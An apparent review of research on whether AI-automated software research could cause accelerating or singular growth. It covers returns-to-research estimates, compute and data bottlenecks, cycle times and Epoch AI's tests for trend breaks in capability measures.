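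The efficiency of running models and the efficiency of training them could easily grow at different rates. Forethought notes that if a new method lets developers make a model half the size, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were like this and developers used it only to run more copies, labour would grow with the square root of training efficiency. The return to research would then have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up. Other methods, such as distillation, mainly reduce the compute needed to run a model, so Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates.

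### Either side of the threshold

If the growth rate starts at g₀, solving the equation gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (r − 1) · g₀ · t).

With g₀ = 1.1 and r = 1.2, the denominator reaches zero after 1/(0.2 × 1.1) ≈ 4.5 years, and efficiency becomes infinite. With r = 0.8, the denominator reaches 2 after the same time, so the growth rate has halved to 0.55.

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
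| Efficiency, r = 0.8 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Growth rate | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Efficiency, r = 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 81 |
| Growth rate | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Efficiency, r = 1.2 | 1 | 3.5 | 18 | 220 | 40,200 |
| Growth rate | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.96 | 3.24 | 9.17 |

After a year, the three curves are at 2.7, 3.0 and 3.5. Existing measurements of efficiency are far too rough to tell these apart, so a feedback loop strong enough to cause runaway growth could go unnoticed for a year or more.

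The date of the singularity depends heavily on r. It is 18 years away if r is 1.05 and less than two years away if r is 1.5. In practice, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

Full automation might also raise the starting growth rate, because AI could supply far more labour than the people it replaces. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In tests, models produced roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computation than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds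 of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Even 10 million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

A large jump in research labour can produce very fast growth even below the threshold. In one of Forethought's examples, efficiency at first doubles in a month and the return to research is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity in under three months. Because efficiency doubles in the first month on both paths, that month's growth alone could not show which path AI was on.

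### Estimates of the return to research

Past human research provides some evidence about the return. If growth was steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected estimates for several areas of software, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. The return was about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for chess programs.

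Eth and Davidson then raised the estimates to about 1 to 4, because the data measured how efficiently software could do an existing task and left out post-training and new capabilities. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had also had more and more compute, whereas a loop that runs on software alone would have a fixed amount. They concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, and that feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

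The second adjustment follows from the equation. Suppose research effort is labour^s × compute^(1−s), where s is labour's share, and only the labour grows. Then

r = 1 + sλ − β.

If s is one half, growth speeds up only if the return to research exceeds 2. This is equivalent to halving the estimated return and keeping the threshold at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, derives a condition of this form. It also finds that the condition is much harder to meet if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

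The raw estimates fall on both sides of 1, and so does the final range. What moves it up and down in between is mostly judgement about things nobody has measured well. That is reasonable support for taking runaway growth seriously, but not for expecting it. Tadepalli lists more recent estimates along with his own:

| What improved | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
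| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The figures for vision and language models come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and the last row is Tadepalli's own figure. That figure is closest to what the feedback loop requires, because it mainly measures how many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run.

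To model progress after full automation, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months. About seven weeks later, the equation gives infinite efficiency, so the last part of the forecast can't be right.

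The value of λ is suspicious too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress 2.6-fold, whereas Jones's model usually assumes that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate. Growth rates alone determine only the ratio λ/β. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, r would be 1.28. Growth would still speed up, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last.

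Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true return could be higher or lower. It could be lower because compute grew throughout the period the estimates cover, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on larger training runs. It could be higher because most estimates leave out post-training, and because a more capable AI might achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, which can distort the result in either direction. The model itself has mostly been tested on industries growing by a few percent a year.

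### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The equation dA/dt = kA^r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute.

They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capability by c%, and that 1% more capability raises research effort by b%. Then 1% more efficiency raises research effort by b × c%. For this to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, λ × b × c has to exceed β, or

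(λ/β) × b × c > 1.

In the fully automated case above, b × c was 1, because research effort was proportional to efficiency. The condition therefore covers both cases.

**Return to research (λ/β).** Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency growth of 3× a year from Ho and colleagues' study of language models, and estimate that staff and experimental compute also grew about 3× a year. The return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

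**Capability's response to efficiency (c).** The parameter c is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when efficiency is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. Across models, multiplying training compute by e goes with a rise of roughly 6.5 points. If better methods are worth as much as extra compute, c is also roughly 6.5, and efficiency has to rise by about 17% to add one point.

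**Research effort's response to capability (b).** There is almost no direct evidence for this term, so Cunningham and colleagues first work out how large it would have to be:

b > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

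For a rough estimate of the actual figure, they note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

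### How far to trust the 9%

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) explains that reports of greater speed tend to overstate the value of AI's help, partly because people use it for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. Workers in that survey put their gains at 1.4× to 2×. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and question framing.

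Kwa (2026) concludes from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. A gain of exactly 2× over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate how much research speeds up, because research also takes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is an increase of only 3% per point.

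The current figure could be higher mainly because 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If half of the fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came with the last four points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is growing. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that fit this view. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

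The return to research is also uncertain. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho estimates for all training, the return is 2.1 and each point has to add only 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. A rough check favours the lower growth rate of 3× a year. If training compute grows 5× a year, a slope of 6.5 implies a gain of about 18 ECI points a year when efficiency grows 3×, and 25 when it grows 10×. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.5 points a year before early 2026. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable to the public index.

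Recent changes in how companies do research could also lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI coding made up 10% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total research effort would grow at a rate of about 1.9 instead of 1.1. Unless efficiency also grew faster, the return would fall below 0.6. No lab publishes the spending figures needed to check this.

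Cunningham and colleagues also propose estimating b from what companies spend. They treat the amount of AI labour as the compute used to run AI researchers, multiplied by C^γ, where C is capability. b then equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only if more than half of all research spending went on running AI, and if γ is 0.15, even 100% would fall just short. These values of γ combine two studies of different tasks and older models, but they suggest that better models alone might not be enough to make the loop sustain itself.

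This calculation leaves out a second loop, in which better methods let AI researchers run on less compute, so more of them can run at once. Cunningham and colleagues find that the two loops together can cross the threshold even if the first can't do so alone. The available evidence suggests the second loop is still weak. When they paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements quickly at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run.

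In a note about the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calibration also dates from September 2026, so it doesn't account for METR's later assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic by October. It is mainly useful for showing which numbers would settle the question. On the figures available in September, the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but a change in any of several poorly measured inputs would reverse that conclusion.

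### Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary

An ultraintelligent machine that could design even better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. In Jones's equation, if β is larger than λ, growth slows down after the initial jump even if AI does all of the research, because improvements get harder to find faster than the AI workforce expands. The return of 0.83 estimated for chess programs would lead to this slowdown.

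The loop can also weaken after it has started. If AI improves only some parts of training, growth may speed up only temporarily. Or AI could become better and better at optimising algorithms without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow kind of acceleration more likely in the near term, because it is easy to check whether a new algorithm is faster. Measured efficiency would then grow faster, while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improved at their old pace.

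Growth can also speed up without full automation. The condition (λ/β) × b × c > 1 requires only that better AI raises research effort by enough, even if people still do part of the work. In its review, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

The work left to people limits the pace of research less and less as AI takes over more tasks, even if the human share never reaches zero. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks and people do the other 5%. Forethought points out that the researchers can then all concentrate on that 5%, so those tasks get 20 times as much human effort as before. If AI takes over half of those tasks, the rest get 40 times the original amount.

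Tadepalli turns this into a precise condition. In his model, AI never automates research completely, and growth speeds up in the long run only if two kinds of progress are both fast enough:

- The cost of running AI on tasks it can already do has to fall quickly, or there will be too little AI labour. If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, developers have to spread the same compute over more work.
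- AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly, or people will hold back the rest of the research, however cheap AI becomes.

He expresses each kind as a return that has to exceed 1. The first is the 1.07 in the table above, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 divided by staff growth of 0.86. For the second, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the growth that came from software, he gets a return of 3.45.

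When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on his choice of ranges and on the model being right. The estimate for automation is especially speculative, because it assumes that METR's benchmark tasks resemble AI research and that every task can eventually be automated. If AI could never do some essential 1% of the work, the limit set by human labour would eventually stop rising.

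His result is compatible with the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues because they estimate whether AI's help was already strong enough in 2026 to make growth speed up, while he estimates what would eventually happen if AI kept getting cheaper and taking over more tasks at recent rates. The loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later, well before AI does every task.

Both analyses also leave out feedback through hardware and the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models better AI as improving other technologies and generating income that pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. Software feedback could therefore be too weak to cross the threshold by itself but still be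 part of a larger loop that does, though that loop would be slower because it requires building factories and data centres.

For the software loop alone, Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than all his other inputs combined. None of the fifth of his draws with the slowest progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

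## What limits the feedback

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that better AI can keep increasing research effort. But research also needs chips for experiments, good judgement about what to try, data for models to learn from, and time to train each new model. A shortage of any of these could prevent a speed-up or end it early.

Many familiar feedback loops don't lead to accelerating growth. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from about 2023, points out that teachers teach other teachers, yet the quality of teaching doesn't explode. It also gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost and can't use the savings to fund faster research. AI research may bring much higher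 returns, but a feedback loop speeds up progress only if the returns are large enough.

### Compute for experiments

AI companies test many of their ideas by training models, so their chips limit how many ideas they can test. If a company can run ten tests a week and one idea in ten works, it finds one improvement a week. Even if AI produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the company still finds one, because it can't test the extra ideas. In that case, labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

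Now suppose AI chooses more carefully which ideas to test, and half of them work. The company then finds five improvements a week with the same chips, so labour has partly substituted for compute. Better selection can't raise that above ten a week, because the company can run only ten tests. To go further, it needs tests that use less compute.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort, here with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

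R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same. Labour and compute both start at 1, and the columns for σ = 1 and σ = 0 use the limits of the formula.

| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
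| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 1.998 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research effort. Growth could then keep speeding up only if improvements became easier to find as efficiency rose. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could also produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. They measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee:

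ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

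The data can't settle which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not bias the results if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

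The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could get better evidence by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

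### Ways around a shortage of chips

In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson propose several ways around limited compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. AI could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study the results more thoroughly. Some research needs little compute, such as work on prompts or on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps.

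Cheaper experiments are less helpful if researchers always need to test ideas near the frontier. The efficiency gains that make an experiment cheaper also let developers train a more powerful frontier model, so the experiment has to grow too. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of useful experiments is

E = x · (research compute / training compute),

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If they can learn what they need from tests a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a high x that never changes only raises the number of experiments once. To keep growth speeding up despite strong complements, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

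Small tests may also miss methods that work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) · T.

With 100 units of compute, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 does not increase capability until compute grows.

They reply that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the past rate of progress how many such methods exist. Eth and Davidson concede a related point, that each increase in compute may have given researchers new easy discoveries to make, and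 that this supply would stop if compute stopped growing.

### Human judgement

Tadepalli's model gives a limit on research when AI can do only some of the work. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and there is no shortage of AI labour, total research effort can rise to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one kind of research task can make up for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The limit is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks, 370 if it can do 90%, and 134,000 if it can do 99%. If every task were indispensable, with a σ of zero, the limits would be only 2, 10 and 100.

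In 80% of his simulations, the cost of running AI was a tighter constraint than the share of tasks it could do. But he leaves compute for experiments out of his model and assumes that AI will keep taking over human tasks at a steady rate. People who expect human judgement to be a lasting bottleneck doubt that assumption.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but with so much friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. AI agents are good at improving one score at a time, such as a model's loss on a test. Building a leading model requires improving many things together without making others worse, and a better score doesn't always give users a better model. During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about software that would design neural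 networks automatically, but the software never changed his job.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people can think of useful work for 300 or 400 every day. Agents running the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

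1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one worker, 100 finish it 9.2 times as fast, and even 10,000 finish it slightly less than ten times as fast.

Some evidence supports him. In tests of AI agents on a small language model, the agents' returns fell much faster than those from human labour, which Cunningham and colleagues put at roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. But AI's research judgement is also improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

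Friction alone doesn't rule out acceleration. If half of every gain is lost to poor coordination, the other half may still be enough to speed up the next round. For growth to stay near its old path, the losses have to grow as AI improves. Lambert thinks they will, because more agents mean more repetition. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the losses don't seem to have grown enough so far to stop progress from speeding up at Anthropic, where METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

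### Data

Much of what AI models can do comes from training on text written by people. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that such text is unlikely to take them far beyond human ability. It also acknowledges the main reply, that AI can produce training data for other AI. In mathematics and programming, for example, software can check which of a model's answers are worth training on.

Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering of web text to give only a one-time boost, but they think developers could keep expanding the data used in post-training, partly by having AI design new exercises. A shortage of data would matter more if most past progress came from better data, as Millidge argues, because AI would then have to speed up the supply of data too. It would matter less if new algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, as Ho and colleagues argue.

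Progress could still stall in areas where software can't reliably score an answer. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even unlimited effective compute might not make a model good at everything. A lack of data on some skills could therefore lead to the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider more likely in the near term.

### Ceilings

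Some parts of training have little room for improvement. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so AI can at most double its efficiency.

Training efficiency as a whole must also have a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is. According to Ord, the best possible neural network may be far less efficient than some other kind of AI, and the best silicon chip may be far from what physics allows. He adds that progress could stop well before either limit because of weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. Different intelligence explosions may therefore end at different levels.

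Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the ceiling is just above human ability. Humans were just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

A ceiling begins to slow growth long before efficiency reaches it. A simple way to include one in the feedback equation is

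dA/dt = kA^r · (1 − A/A_max).

The growth rate then peaks when A/A_max = (r − 1)/r. If r is 1.2, the peak comes at a sixth of the maximum. With the same r and no ceiling, efficiency that starts out growing 3× a year would become infinite after about 4.5 years. With a ceiling, the size of the speed-up depends on how much improvement is possible. If efficiency can improve only 1,000-fold in total, the growth rate peaks at 2.3 times its starting value, or about 13× a year. If it can improve a million-fold, the growth rate peaks at about nine times its starting value.

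### How long each cycle takes

In the feedback equation, each gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and start using a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose every cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current level of capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is super-exponential, but capability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. If improvement were continuous and followed dA/dt = A², capability would reach infinity after one year.

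Shorter cycles change this conclusion only if they keep getting shorter with no minimum length. Singular growth requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. As with the gaps between one-time gains, halving the length each time is enough, but cycles of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. Adding just 1 to capability per cycle is enough to reach infinity if the cycles meet this condition, but even enormous gains per cycle are not enough if they don't.

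Doubling times can be misleading because they can keep shrinking without growth ever reaching a singularity. This happens in the example with yearly cycles, where each generation still takes a year.

Training the largest models can take months, which seems to set a minimum time for each round of improvement. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. After a 30-fold gain, developers could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. They would also have more reason to hurry if models went out of date faster. If developers kept shortening their runs, training time could approach zero.

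Ord agrees that generation times could fall a lot, but thinks it very unlikely that they could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent might redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The fastest feedback loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same.

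### Why early measurements can't settle the matter

The growth rate of AI capability can keep rising, and growth can become extremely fast, while capability stays finite at every date. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. The measure then grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, however, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity.

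Whether growth is singular depends on how generation times change over the entire future, so a few months of data can't settle this without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve. If there is evidence that a small improvement speeds up the next one by enough to sustain acceleration, Ord still counts it as a limited reason to expect an explosion. He recommends also tracking generation times, and suggests that governments could require leading labs to report them.

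A minimum cycle time can leave growth unchanged until late in the process. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, each cycle multiplies efficiency by 1.73, and each takes 10% less time than the last. Growth starts at 3× a year, and efficiency reaches infinity after 60 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, efficiency follows the same path for the first 50 months, rising about 11,000-fold. Growth then settles at 729× a year.

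### From human speed to machine speed

The second path in that example resembles the one Ord finds plausible. At first, growth is exponential at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Eventually efficiency levels off near a ceiling.

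During the transition, the growth rate follows an S-shaped curve from its old value to a higher one. In a one-time gain, the extra *level* of efficiency follows such a curve, so the growth rate rises and then falls back. The table compares the two, leaving out the final ceiling. Both start from a trend of 3× a year, with a midpoint in year 3 and a τ of half a year. The one-time gain is ninefold, while the transition triples the exponential growth rate, from 3× to 27× a year.

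| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace per year, one-time gain | 3.2× | 4.8× | 9× | 4.8× | 3.2× | 3.0× |
| Pace per year, S-shaped growth rate | 3.1× | 3.9× | 9× | 21× | 26× | 27× |
| Years ahead of trend, one-time gain | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Years ahead of trend, S-shaped growth rate | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Up to year 3, the two paths are hard to tell apart, with the one-time gain slightly ahead. Later, the growth rate on the one-time path falls back, while the rate on the other path settles at its new level, where efficiency gains two extra years of progress every year.

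A minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but AI progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, developers would make a decade of human-speed progress each year. Ord warns that this alone could be dangerous.

### Acceleration through the wider economy

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that a large acceleration would come more from automating the whole economy than from software research. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because real projects involve many messy details besides writing code and interpreting results. Even with abundant AI labour, he expects a software-only acceleration to fade because of shortages of experimental compute and data.

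He also expects AI workers to need a lot of compute. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at recent tasks that AI agents do by themselves. If this pattern continues, the first AI systems able to replace researchers will be expensive to run, and companies will have far fewer of them than you would estimate by simply counting today's chips.

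In Erdil's account, AI first automates much of the economy. The extra output then pays for more chips, data and research, which improve AI further. This feedback loop avoids many of the shortages that could stop a software loop. But it can start only after AI is doing a large share of the world's work, so it can't do much to make that happen sooner.

He admits that his arguments against a software-only explosion are "not very strong", and thinks it is about as likely as not if they fail. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the following decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He expected little to speed up before AI had automated most of the economy, and the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic in 2026, well before that point, counts against this. But it was roughly a doubling in a capability score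 while compute was also growing, so it is weak evidence about a tenfold speed-up with almost no new chips.

The economic loop depends on new data centres, which local residents may oppose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

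## Testing whether progress has already sped up

A one-time gain or a strong feedback loop would bend the training efficiency curve upward, so researchers can look for a bend. They mostly look in capability scores, which they can measure for each new model without knowing how much compute went into training it. Higher spending can also raise these scores, so a bend in capability is only indirect evidence of a bend in training efficiency.

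### How to test for a break

A study that Epoch AI published in April 2026 shows how such a test works. It used four measures:

- the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks
- a similar index for WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no access to outside tools

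For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that model i answers question j correctly with probability

σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j)),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all of these together puts models on one scale even if they answered different questions.

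The researchers then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants to estimate. The last column gives each curve's meaning for time horizons, where y is already a logarithm.

| Curve | Formula | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady exponential |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new exponential rate |
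| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | One exponential rate, or a change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Doubly exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Singular |

A curve with more constants can usually pass closer to the data used to fit it, so a close fit to the past proves little. Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. For time horizons, the first round used only data up to January 2024. The researchers fitted every curve to that data, extended it and measured how far it missed the later results. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off,

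error = √(average of (actual y − predicted y)²).

For time horizons, an error of 0.69 means that predictions miss by about a factor of two.

The result could still depend on a few influential models or on how often companies release new ones. Epoch AI repeated the test with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with values filled in between releases so that a cluster of launches would not look like faster progress. It also dropped single observations, or blocks covering a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve fit best. It describes this last check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

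### What the test found

Progress sped up on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The same speedup would raise growth of 3.3× a year to between 11× and 35× a year.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions, though a break could easily go undetected in such a short record. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like these, which allow few attempts and no tools.

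The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Several other changes arrived within the same few months, including models computing for longer when answering. The test can show roughly when progress sped up, but it can't separate these causes. It also can't show that the faster pace will last, because a temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning would have looked much the same by April 2026.

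The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. In January 2024, nobody would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release a preview of the first one until that September. The test shows that drawing separate lines forecasts well once some reasoning models exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used this method to forecast the break.

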